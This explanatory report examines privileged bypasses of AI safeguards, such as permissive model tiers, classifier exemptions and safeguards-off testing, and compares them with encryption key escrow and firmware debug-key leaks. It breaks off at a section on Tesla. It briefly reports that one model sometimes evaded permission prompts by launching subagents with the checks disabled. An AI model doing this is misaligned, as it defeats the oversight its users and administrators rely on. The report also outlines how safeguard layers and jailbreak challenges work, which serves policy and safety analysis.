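# Privileged bypasses of AI safeguards and the risks they carry

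## What a privileged bypass is and why AI developers build them

A privileged bypass is a way, built deliberately, for chosen people or programs to switch off or weaken a safeguard that applies to everyone else. In AI, a safeguard is any measure that stops a system from doing harm or helping a user do harm. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now find and exploit software flaws and carry out parts of biological research, so the companies that sell them add safeguards. These companies also make exceptions for testers, vetted customers, their own staff and governments.

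Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sells versions with and without such an exception as separate products. On November 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to anyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter review of the release, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the two differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive on Mythos, mainly in those two fields.

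The arrangement dates from June 2026, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Until then, it had not released models this strong to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company released a public version less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient. New safeguards made that release possible, and the arrangement exempts approved customers from them.

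### The layers around a hosted model

Suppose a security engineer wants to confirm that a patch works, and asks a model for a working exploit against their own company's code. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. The model is hosted, meaning it runs on the AI developer's servers and customers reach it over the internet.

The request includes a credential, a secret such as a password or API key, which the service accepts as proof of which account sent it. The service then looks up the rights the developer has given that account. Only the developer can change those rights. But the service doesn't check who is using the credential, so anyone who has a valid one can use the account's rights.

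The next safeguard is the operator's instructions. An operator is a business or person that deploys a model and instructs it within limits set by the developer. These instructions, called the system prompt, come before the user's words in the text the model processes, and they provide some protection. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat site, than through direct access with no system prompt. An operator can rewrite the system prompt or leave it empty.

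When the model then starts to answer, its training affects whether it refuses. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and this tendency is stored in the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves, so no account setting can delete it. The developer can remove the refusals with further training, or keep a copy of the model that was never trained to refuse. A skilled user can do the same with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

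A classifier is a program, separate from the model, that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes a two-stage design for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic by examining the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Flagged traffic goes to a second language model, and the two results together determine whether to block it. After a block, users of most Anthropic products get an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists Opus 4.8 as the substitute for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, so the engineer's request would probably go to Opus 4.8. Because a classifier is separate from the model's weights, the developer can relax it for one account and leave it running for all the others,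 which is essentially how one model can be both Fable and Mythos.

Some checks run after the model has answered. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that offline classifiers can outperform live ones because they do not have to keep up with a conversation. They need stored conversations, and Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days by default. It makes exceptions here too, letting eligible customers use Fable 5.2 with no retention for now. This option will last until Anthropic releases a system it is preparing, which will run the monitoring inside a customer's own storage.

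The last layer applies when the model acts on a computer, editing files or running commands. Before a risky step, the software around the model asks a person for permission. The user or the machine's administrator can often turn these prompts off. Anthropic found very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 bypassed them without anyone's permission by launching subagents (other model instances that take on part of a task) with permission checks disabled.

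No single switch turns off every safeguard, so "safeguards off" can mean several different things. The system card for Mythos 5.1 describes the model as having no safeguards, even though only the classifiers were off. The model still had its training, and the card reports that it refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

### Three kinds of bypass, and the jailbreak

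Privileged bypasses of these layers fall into three groups:

- Debug keys and hidden settings. Engineers build them to test or repair a product, usually without telling its users, and may leave them in place when the product ships.
- Overrides that a developer grants to operators, customers or governments. Mythos is one. Security teams apply for it through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and the company can later narrow or withdraw the grant. A grant can also be indirect: any Claude Enterprise customer can use Claude Security, a code scanner that ran on Mythos 5.1 as of September 2026, without having direct access to the model.
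- Developer bypasses for testing and daily work. These include model versions without refusals, coding agents that run without permission prompts, and safeguards-off testing, which means running a model without its usual refusals or classifiers to measure what it can do.

The groups overlap a little. For example, an outside evaluator who receives a model without refusals has a granted override that exists for testing.

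A jailbreak, unlike a privileged bypass, is a way past a safeguard that its builder did not intend. In a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic describes jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". The two may look the same from the outside, because in both cases the model does what it would normally refuse to do, but they take very different amounts of effort from the person attempting them.

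Anthropic has measured part of that difference. In a public challenge described in its 2025 safeguards report, it asked volunteers to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an early set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four managed all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. Anthropic then compared successful jailbreak answers with those of a "helpful-only" model, a version without safeguards. The helpful-only answers scored higher on seven of the eight questions, in one case 9.6 against 6.0. Part of that gap arose because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. Even so, jailbreaks tended to be slow to find and to return poorer answers, whereas a privileged bypass works the first time, at whatever strength its builder chose.

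Jailbreaks and privileged bypasses also differ in how developers can fix them. After a jailbreak of Fable 5 came to light in June 2026, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). A developer cannot patch a privileged bypass in that way without taking it from the people it serves. And if a thief logs in with an approved customer's credential, the model has no defect to patch, because the bypass is working as designed.

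### Why developers build them

Much of the pressure to build privileged bypasses comes from requests that are harmless from one person and dangerous from another. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone about to fix the code or someone about to attack it. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and puts exploit writing in the one it calls high-risk dual use. It says legitimate and harmful uses in that category differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. For Fable 5, the company chose to block such requests from everyone "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".

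A developer could try to judge each request without considering who sent it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes scoring requests on five properties, including their contribution to an attack, their value to defenders and how often legitimate users make them. This would help a developer draw the line more consistently. But if the engineer and an attacker typed the same sentence about the same code, their requests would get the same score, so the developer could not use it to tell them apart.

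Filters also stop a good deal of legitimate work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts, all legitimate, that student teams wrote while defending live systems in a US college competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that stated an authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded the prompts to remove the statement, refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. They suggest that models may have learned to treat such statements as a warning sign because attackers often make them falsely.

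Those models are old, and a newer one has erred in the opposite direction. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does, and considers this a fault. Neither behaviour helps an honest defender much, because a claim made in a chat doesn't prove who wrote it. Developers therefore have a strong reason to check identity outside the conversation and attach the permission to an account.

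Better filters can reduce the problem. When Fable 5 launched, its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they caught most requests in biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* presents this breadth as a trade-off for releasing the model early. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85% by August. It still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Engineering can remove the false alarms, but demand for exceptions will persist for work that both a vaccine researcher and a weapons builder might want done.

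Developers also build bypasses to measure how dangerous a model is, which they cannot do with its safeguards on. On tests of hacking ability, Fable 5.1's classifiers fired so consistently that its performance was nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8, the model that answered in its place. Anthropic therefore tested Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off. In one test, the model produced a working exploit for the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. The test used flaws that a later version of Firefox had already fixed, and it ran without some of the browser's outer defences. Results like these led Anthropic to put extra protections on the public version.

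The unprotected model also exists whether or not anyone asks for it, because developers first train a model on a huge body of text and only afterwards shape it into an assistant that declines some requests. Anthropic says that several versions exist during training, including a helpful-only one with no safeguards. This differs from encryption, where engineers have to add the bypass. An AI developer therefore has to decide who may access the versions without safeguards.

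### Unlocking and stopping

The bypasses above all unlock something. Authorities and developers may also want the reverse, a kill switch that can slow, suspend or shut down an AI system on command. Like those bypasses, it gives a few people power over a system that many others rely on.

The jailbreak of Fable 5 led to a stop of this sort. It prompted the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until July 1, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

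An unlock fails when the wrong person uses it. That person can then do whatever harm the model allows without the safeguard, and it may go unnoticed because the session looks authorised. A stop can fail by not working in an emergency, or by cutting off too many people, as in June, when an order about some users took the service away from all of them in full public view. Protections that suit one kind of bypass can weaken the other. Requiring several people to agree, for example, makes it harder for a rogue employee to unlock a model but delays a genuine emergency stop.

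For thirty years cryptographers have warned that giving trusted parties special access to encrypted systems endangers everyone who relies on those systems. AI developers who build privileged bypasses assume they can choose the right people, keep the bypass from reaching anyone else and revoke it if something goes wrong. In May 2025 Anthropic listed "exploiting exemptions for trusted users" among the ways an attacker might get sustained help with a weapon, though it considered this unlikely given its safeguards. It also hired outside firms to watch for markets in leaked keys from exempt organisations. The risk depends on whether such bypasses stay with their intended holders and how far the damage spreads when one leaks.

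## What the encryption dispute found about built-in access

Governments and cryptographers have argued since the early 1990s about whether a bypass of encryption can be restricted to the people it is meant for. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Police and intelligence agencies want exceptional access, also called lawful access, which is a built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data without the user's consent. The US government announced a complete design for such access in April 1993, and a year later a researcher with a borrowed sample found a way around it.

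### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone accessory that would encrypt calls between two ordinary phones. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, hurriedly drew up an alternative, the Clipper chip. AT&T agreed to use the chip, and the government agreed to buy a large number of the new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each. Other manufacturers had a reason to adopt it too, because US law treated strong encryption as a munition that needed a special export licence, but let companies export products containing Clipper freely.

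Clipper relied on key escrow, which means storing copies of decryption keys with a third party for later authorised use. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, described how it worked:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a serial number of 32 bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1) and a secret unit key that no other chip has. Two federal agencies, the escrow agents, each keep half of a copy of the unit key.
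2. When a call begins, the two devices agree on a session key, an 80-bit number that encrypts only this conversation.
3. The caller's chip encrypts the session key with its own unit key. It adds its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from the other data so that the receiver can detect tampering. It then encrypts the whole package with a family key, which all the chips share. The 128-bit result is the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF.
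4. The caller's chip sends the LEAF along with the call. The receiving chip refuses to decrypt anything until it has a LEAF that passes its check.
5. Investigators who want to listen record both the call and the LEAF. They open the LEAF with the family key, read the serial number and take it, with legal authorisation, to the escrow agents. Each agent returns its half of the unit key. The investigators combine the halves, recover the session key and decrypt the call.

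Writing E_X for encryption with key X, the scheme is:

LEAF = E_family(serial number, E_unit(session key), checksum)

unit key = half A ⊕ half B

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If the halves are properly random, one half alone gives no information about the unit key, so a corrupt official at one agency could not decrypt a call. This protection ended when the agents released both halves. Although the session key changed with every call, the chip's unit key stayed the same, so investigators who had it could decrypt every other call they had recorded from that chip.

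### The flaw in the checksum

Blaze worked at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm. The NSA lent him prototype cards containing a version of the chip and agreed to let him publish his findings. He asked what stopped people from using the chip's strong cipher without sending a working LEAF, while most critics were asking whether anyone should trust the government with the keys.

The LEAF's checksum was too short to prevent forgery. The receiving chip doesn't have the caller's unit key, so it can't verify that the LEAF contains the session key. It can only test the checksum, which has 16 bits and therefore 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could try random strings on their own card until it accepted one, then send that string in place of a real LEAF. The other person's chip would accept it, but investigators who decrypted it would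 find random bits where the serial number and session key should be.

Each try took about 38 milliseconds on Blaze's equipment, so the average search took 65,536 × 38 ms, or about 42 minutes. The search is easy to split among several cards, and 60 of them could finish it in under 45 seconds.

Blaze acknowledged that a 42-minute wait made the method impractical for phone calls, which were probably the government's richest source of wiretap evidence. It was better suited to email, fax and stored files, where a delay matters less. He had tested prototypes, and he understood that the NSA planned to add features to guard against such attacks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had issued the standard, replied in June 1994 that the scheme had met its "basic design objective" of secure communications that police could still wiretap with authorisation, and that no other available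 technology did so (NIST, 1994).

A longer checksum was the obvious fix, but the 128-bit field had no room for one, and enlarging the field meant redesigning many of the chips and the products built around them. Slowing each check to two seconds would have annoyed honest callers and made the search only about 50 times longer. If the chip shut itself down after too many bad LEAFs, an attacker could disable it by sending noise down the line. Two people who wanted to evade the system together had easier methods, which Blaze thought particularly hard to prevent. He doubted that anyone could build a version that was both generally useful and resistant to every kind of abuse.

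The flaw hindered wiretappers but gave nobody a way to decrypt someone else's calls. Blaze noted that, for the people talking, a useless LEAF was in a sense safer than a real one. Clipper is therefore good evidence that a bypass is hard to engineer, even for one of the world's most skilled cryptographic agencies. It provides little evidence about whether escrowed keys leak, because the scheme never became large enough to test this, and AT&T was the only company to make a full product with it.

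Blaze later judged that key escrow would have failed even with a stronger checksum. The growing database of keys would have attracted thieves, and the Clipper chip made people pay for hardware when software could encrypt at almost no cost. The government tried several successors before giving up around 2000. Critics of AI kill switches have since compared them to Clipper.

### The argument of "Keys Under Doormats"

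About fifteen years later, James Comey, then director of the FBI, and David Cameron, then the British prime minister, reopened the question by calling for laws requiring access. Fifteen computer scientists and security experts, including Blaze, responded with *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). Many of them had also written a 1997 report against key escrow. The 2015 paper examined whether engineers could build exceptional access without creating large security holes, and did not object to lawful surveillance as such. No government had published a design, so the group worked from officials' statements and two imagined cases, a global messaging app and a locked smartphone.

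In a messaging app with end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices have the keys. To give police access, the developer could have the app encrypt each message's key a second time, for an escrow agent. Abelson and colleagues object that this undoes two security improvements. The first is forward secrecy, in which an app makes a new key for each exchange and deletes it afterwards, so that a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. An escrow key has to open old messages, so its theft exposes every message whose key was encrypted with it. The second is authenticated encryption, which uses the same key to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. Someone who obtains that key can forge messages as well as read them.

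"Keys Under Doormats" also objects to the added complexity. Each new software feature can interact with others in ways its designers did not expect, and hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add the access feature. It would be harder to test because police would use it secretly. The paper reports that when the NSA examined telephone switches built to allow government wiretaps, it found security problems in every switch submitted.

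A key that opens everyone's data is worth a great deal to a thief. Engineers would normally protect it by keeping it offline or by splitting it among several holders, as Clipper's designers did with the unit key. Abelson and colleagues argue that police need data too quickly for either measure to be practical. In their smartphone case, the manufacturer would also have to verify requests from thousands of police agencies around the world and confirm that each agency lawfully had the phone.

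The paper says legal jurisdiction may be the greatest obstacle to built-in access. For example, it is unclear whether a British developer whose app has users in China would have to give Chinese police access too. The paper predicts that if the UK passed a law requiring built-in access, other countries would follow.

Many companies already keep copies of the keys to their employees' laptops, and Abelson and colleagues concede that this works "tolerably well". But they doubt that it can scale to many competing products, police forces and legal systems. A single AI developer that manages exceptions on its own servers is more like the company with the laptops, at least while few of its customers have exceptions.

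The argument has a gap too. It shows how exceptional access can fail, but doesn't estimate how often it would or weigh the failures against the crimes that access might help solve. Its authors reply that anyone proposing such a system should first publish a design that others can analyse. They compare the demand for access to a rule that every aeroplane must be controllable from the ground. The rule would help in a hijacking, but few people take it seriously once they consider what could go wrong.

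### Five warnings

The case against exceptional access comes down to five warnings, which can be checked against AI systems:

- The key leaks. Thieves go after whatever opens the most, and a secret that several organisations must be able to use at short notice is hard to protect. For an AI model, the key might be a customer's credential or a copy of the model without refusals.
- Its holders misuse it. An insider, someone who misuses access that an organisation properly granted, needs no break-in, and much of what they do looks like ordinary work.
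- The mechanism adds new flaws. Code written to let one party in can let others in, or can fail to do its own job, as Clipper's did.
- Every user inherits the risk. Police may want one suspect's messages, but the change that makes those messages readable goes into everyone's app. An AI developer can often limit an exception to one account, in which case the danger falls mainly on outsiders whom the account holder might attack.
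- Other governments demand the same. A company that has built access for one state can no longer tell another that the thing is impossible.

### What happened to systems with built-in access

Phone networks offer the best evidence, because many countries require carriers to build in wiretapping. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, someone used such a system to tap about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister and the heads of the defence and justice ministries. According to Abelson and colleagues, Vodafone Greece had bought a telephone switch from Ericsson without ordering wiretapping functions, but an upgrade in 2003 added them. Because Vodafone had not ordered the functions, it also lacked the auditing features that went with them. An unauthorised person switched the functions on, and the surveillance was discovered only after some text messages went astray.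 The people responsible were still unknown in 2015.

The Greek case closely fits the warnings because the intruder used the access mechanism itself against people it was never meant to target. It also shows that a bypass can be dangerous when its owner has no use for it and does not monitor it.

According to the same paper, insiders at Telecom Italia apparently enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, including judges, journalists, and business and political leaders. They appear to have done it for money, possibly through blackmail.

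On December 17, 2015, Juniper Networks, a US maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software on its NetScreen firewalls. Businesses and governments used these firewalls to run virtual private networks, which are encrypted links between their sites. Encryption needs random numbers that outsiders can't predict, and ScreenOS produced them with Dual EC, an NSA-designed generator whose output depends on a fixed constant. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, had shown that whoever chose the constant could also hold a matching secret and use it to predict the numbers. Juniper said it had picked its own constant, but somebody replaced it in 2012.

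Checkoway and colleagues analyzed the software in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016) and found that anyone who knew the secret behind the new constant could decrypt the firewalls' private traffic just by recording it. The change had stayed in place for about three years. According to a 2020 Reuters report, Juniper told members of Congress that an unnamed national government had repurposed a mechanism first created by the NSA.

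The intruders changed the generator to work with a secret key of their own, so they didn't need to steal an NSA key. Because the generator already had room for a secret key, the change was small and hard to notice. The NSA has never confirmed that it built Dual EC as a bypass, though documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 led many cryptographers to conclude that it had. How much traffic the intruders read is also unknown.

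The largest known case became public in October 2024, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Chinese hacking group, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into US carriers including AT&T and Verizon and may have reached the systems they use for court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed much of this on November 13. The hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some of the information that US police had requested under court orders. By the end of December the White House had counted nine affected carriers.

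A foreign spy service can use a list of wiretap targets to learn which of its agents have been discovered. Abelson and colleagues mention an earlier intrusion by Chinese hackers into Google's database of surveillance targets. Public accounts don't show that the Salt Typhoon hackers entered the carriers' networks through the wiretap systems, and the hackers would probably have stolen call records even if the carriers had no such systems. The breach is strong evidence that built-in access attracts intruders who are already inside a network, but weaker evidence that it lets them in. That December, CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, the kind to which police forces have been seeking exceptional access.

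The known cases are few compared with the number of legal wiretaps. US authorities reported 3,194 legal wiretaps in 2010 alone, and Abelson and colleagues write of "a small but troubling number of cases". But other failures may never have come to light, because secret access is hard to audit from outside. The Greek taps went unnoticed for ten months, the Juniper change for three years and the Italian wiretapping for about ten years.

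### What police and intelligence agencies say they lose

Investigators complain that a judge can authorise a search and it can still find nothing. In 2015 Cameron said Britain should not allow a means of communication that the state could not read even with a warrant signed by the home secretary. Comey rejected the term "back door" and said he wanted a front door, with clear rules and court orders. The British government still makes this case. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson, who argued that "the online world is no different" from a criminal's home, parcels or car, to which a judge can already authorise access.

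Police have had trouble showing how much evidence they lose to encryption. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, and that in the worst case none would be. In the US wiretap figures for 2010, Blaze found six cases in which investigators had encountered encryption, and none in which it had kept them from the evidence. He attributed this to investigators working around the encryption. A suspect's phone or laptop has to display messages in readable form, so police can seize the device or, with a warrant, break into it. In 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that the FBI had overstated how many phones it could not open the previous year, giving a figure of nearly 7,800 when the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

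Even the corrected count includes over a thousand phones connected to investigations. Blaze's figures date from before Apple and WhatsApp made strong encryption the default for hundreds of millions of people. Wiretap statistics also leave out the taps that police never requested because they expected to hear nothing. Investigators do lose access because of encryption, but how much is uncertain, and neither side has good recent figures.

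Some officials accept that access carries risks but argue that engineers can manage them. Comey argued that companies should design access in from the start, when they can deal with security problems, rather than patch something together when a court order arrives. In a 2018 essay, technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, responded to two common objections. They expected the details of any scheme to become public anyway, and they did not think criminals would move to another service once they knew of it. Cryptographers and officials have also proposed designs meant to make exceptional access safe.

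Critics find it harder to dismiss the argument that similar access already exists. Cloud companies hold the keys to much of what their customers store and hand over data when a court requires it, as Apple does with ordinary iCloud accounts. This arrangement carries some of the same dangers as key escrow, but most people accept it, partly because the company can restore access when a customer forgets a password. That doesn't mean everyone should have to accept it, and the British government's dispute with Apple is about whether customers may choose stronger protection.

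### The UK order to Apple

Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, keeps the encryption keys only on the user's devices, so Apple cannot open the account even for a court. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the means of providing data. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received one. Apple withdrew the setting from British users that month, and Martin writes that by doing so it appears to have effectively complied with the order.

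The withdrawal took the choice away from everyone in the country, although only a tiny share could have been under investigation. It also shows that a government can weaken security without anyone building a new back door. The government says the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability it already had.

The dispute soon involved other countries' interests. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) recounts that in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand for a back door that would have reached Americans' data. On October 1 the *Financial Times* reported that the British government had issued a new order in September. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new order covered only users in the UK. British users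 therefore remained subject to the demand after a powerful ally had protected its own citizens.

Apple's first legal challenge ended after a change of circumstances, and Apple filed a second in July 2026. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty are pursuing a parallel case with two other claimants. For most of this time, the government refused to say whether any notice existed. On November 19, 2026, the tribunal rejected that position and stated that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". The tribunal did not decide whether the notice is lawful, and the full hearing is due in the first half of 2027.

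Abelson and colleagues asked governments to publish their technical requirements so that outsiders could look for flaws, as Blaze had done with Clipper. Outsiders can't do this with the notice to Apple because its details remain secret. Two members of the US Congress complained to the tribunal that the UK had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general on the matter while forbidding it to discuss the details with Congress.

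### Proposals in the European Union and Canada

The current European dispute is over scanning private messages. A temporary exemption in EU privacy law lets online platforms screen them for child sexual abuse material. In July 2026 the European Parliament agreed to extend the exemption but wanted encrypted communications left out, according to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*. Two weeks later the EU extended the scheme until 2028, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). The exemption permits scanning but does not require it, so it stops well short of the British notice.

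Canada's Bill C-22 would go further by letting the government require electronic service providers to build and maintain the means for authorised persons to access information. Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt (2026) note in *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part III* that this term covers small developers and open-source projects as well as large companies, and that the minister could impose these duties on any provider by order. The bill excuses a provider from any duty that would in effect require it to introduce a "systemic vulnerability". On that basis, the public safety ministry argues that the bill requires no back doors, according to anoni.net's *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026). The same article cites a researcher at Citizen Lab, a digital rights group at the University of Toronto, who opposes leaving weaknesses in communications systems, partly because the threat from AI-assisted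 attacks has changed a lot since June.

The strength of the exemption depends on its wording. Lyn and colleagues think the amended bill may protect end-to-end encryption but offers little assurance for the encryption that secures ordinary web browsing, so an order could expose the full content of the pages people visit. *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026) reports that a Senate committee tightened the definition of a systemic vulnerability in November. The committee also required every obligation to be necessary and proportionate, a change the government opposes.

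Neither police nor technology companies accept the public safety minister's description of the bill as a compromise that leaves encryption alone apart from a "minor opening". *Is Compromise on Encryption Possible?* (Geist, 2026) found that police say the bill adds little to what they can already obtain, while nearly two dozen technology companies and industry groups say it leaves every user at risk. Both may be right. An exemption strict enough to keep everyone's encryption intact would leave police with about the access they have now, and a looser one would expose people who are under no suspicion.

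The Senate passed the bill on December 3, 2026, by 58 votes to 6, and returned it to the House of Commons with amendments. *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026) describes a last attempt that day to bar the government from using the new powers to make providers decrypt data or weaken encryption. Senator Tony Dean opposed this amendment, calling it an erosion of powers that police had sought for two decades, and unnecessary because the bill does not touch end-to-end encryption. Another senator asked how it could be both, and Dean replied, "I obviously believe it can." The Senate rejected the amendment by 49 votes to 13.

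In the same debate a supporter asked why Canada should demand less of Apple, Google and Signal than the United States does. Abelson and colleagues expected such laws to spread through comparisons like this one, although the comparison was mistaken. Geist notes that the US wiretap law on which the clause draws covers telephone carriers and expressly excludes messaging services, whereas the Canadian bill includes them. In their 2015 paper, Abelson and colleagues also asked how many companies would leave countries that required access. Signal has told committees of both houses that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service.

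## Debug keys and hidden settings in firmware, cars and language models

Engineers also build bypasses that no government has asked for, such as the keys and settings they use to test a product. In two cases involving firmware, the software that starts a machine before its operating system loads, these test tools ended up on devices that customers bought.

### Microsoft's debug policy

Secure Boot protects a computer from malicious software that loads before the operating system. The firmware holds a list of trusted keys and runs a startup program only if its signature matches one of them. Owners of many desktop PCs can turn Secure Boot off, but Microsoft locked it on for devices such as Windows phones and Windows RT tablets.

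Microsoft's programmers still needed to test new builds on locked devices. According to Hackett (2016), in *Uh-oh! Microsoft Leaks ‘Golden Keys’ to Windows Devices*, they presumably did so with a debug policy, a small file of startup rules that switched off the usual checks. Two researchers, MY123 and Slipstream, apparently found the policy on devices that Microsoft had shipped. *Microsoft Leaks Its Golden Key* (Tsai, 2016) quotes the security developer Matthew Garrett, who explained that older versions of the Windows startup program accepted the policy on machines it was never meant for.

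The researchers reported the problem in March 2016. In July, Microsoft (2016) blocked the affected policies, and the researchers found a way around the fix. In August, Microsoft blocked the startup programs that accepted the policies. Slipstream argued that the company could never block all of them, because doing so would break installation discs, recovery partitions and backups that contain the same programs.

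Microsoft told Hackett that the technique required both physical access and administrator rights, did not affect desktop or enterprise PCs, and left encryption intact. But in its July bulletin, the company had listed ordinary editions of Windows 8.1 and Windows 10 as affected, and had written that an attacker needed either administrator rights or physical access. It had also warned that an attacker could bypass a Secure Boot check used by BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption. It knew of no actual attacks.

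Slipstream presented the leak as proof that the FBI should not have a "secure golden key" to encrypted devices. Shostack (2016) answered the question in his title, *What does the MS Secure Boot Issue teach us about key escrow?*, with "Nothing". As far as he could tell, no key had leaked, and Microsoft had built an authorisation system with a design flaw. He is right that this was not a stolen master key, but the flaw fits another of the five warnings from the encryption dispute, that a bypass mechanism adds new flaws.

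### PKfail: test keys in commercial devices

In the PKfail case, a secret key leaked. Secure Boot depends on a platform key, whose private half lets its holder change which other keys a device trusts. Each manufacturer should make its own, but many buy their firmware from specialists such as American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies a test key so that customers can build and try the software. AMI labelled its test keys "DO NOT TRUST", but some manufacturers shipped them anyway. In *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), the CERT Coordination Center, a US group that coordinates responses to security flaws, reported that no software check enforced the label.

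By January 2023, the private half of one test key was on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. *PKfail* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2024) reports that AMI got the last copies taken down in June 2023. Manufacturers were still releasing firmware with the leaked key as late as June 2024. Binarly, the security firm where Matrosov and Pagani work, discovered the problem and disclosed it in July 2024.

Schneier's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (2024) relayed the first reports, which counted more than 200 affected device models from five companies. Matrosov and Pagani's *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (2025) later put the number at 364 products from seven companies, including Dell, Lenovo and Intel. Binarly's *PKFail* (2024) estimates that millions of devices contain the key. It was one of 22 test keys that the researchers found in 80,000 firmware images spanning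 more than ten years, and about 10% of those images used a test key. When Binarly let the public upload firmware for checking, 1,258 of 12,662 images had an untrusted key, and the affected devices included cash machines and voting machines.

AMI could not repair these devices centrally, so each manufacturer had to publish an update for each model, and each owner had to install it. Intel replied that its affected products were no longer supported. In January 2025, CERT/CC still listed the status of nine of the 15 companies it had contacted as unknown, among them Dell, HP and Lenovo. Most security software cannot inspect firmware, so few owners would have noticed the problem. Manufacturers had plenty of warning, since the same fault had appeared in a public vulnerability list in 2016. By the time of their 2025 talk, Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected firmware among that year's releases,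 which suggests that manufacturers have fixed new products faster than old ones.

AMD protected processor updates with an example key that was already public in a US government standards document. It reused the key across several generations of chips until Google researchers noticed.

Revocation can also fail when there is a central list of banned software. In July 2024 Microsoft banned some startup programs that could bypass Secure Boot, but the list used by other suppliers lacked the change for about six months. Ars Technica's *Microsoft’s Secure Boot has been broken for a decade* (July 2026) reported that old startup programs Microsoft had never revoked still made Secure Boot easy to bypass. Researchers at the security firm ESET discovered the problem, according to Privacy Guides' *Secure Boot Easily Bypassable Using Decade-Old Vulnerabilities* (2026).

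### Tesla's hidden Autopilot setting

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. To check that the driver is paying attention, the car prompts them to apply a little turning force to the steering wheel. In 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, learned that Tesla had introduced a setting that let drivers go for extended periods without these prompts.

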